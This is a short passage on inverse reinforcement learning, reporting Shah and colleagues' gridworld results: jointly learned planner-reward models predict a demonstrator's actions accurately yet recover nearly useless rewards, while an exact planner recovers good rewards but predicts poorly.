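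A model can predict behavior well and still infer the wrong reward. Shah and colleagues moved the walls in their grids and tested how well each method predicted an optimal demonstrator's next action. The most accurate method, at 72%, learned the planner and the reward together without starting from a near-optimal planner. Its inferred rewards earned under 3% of the maximum. The exact planner, whose inferred rewards earned 98%, predicted only 26% of the actions. Several actions were often equally good, which lowers these accuracy figures, but the ranking shows that a model with a flexible planner can predict well even when its inferred reward is useless. Predictive accuracy is therefore a more informative check on the reward when the competing models use simple planners with few adjustable parameters.
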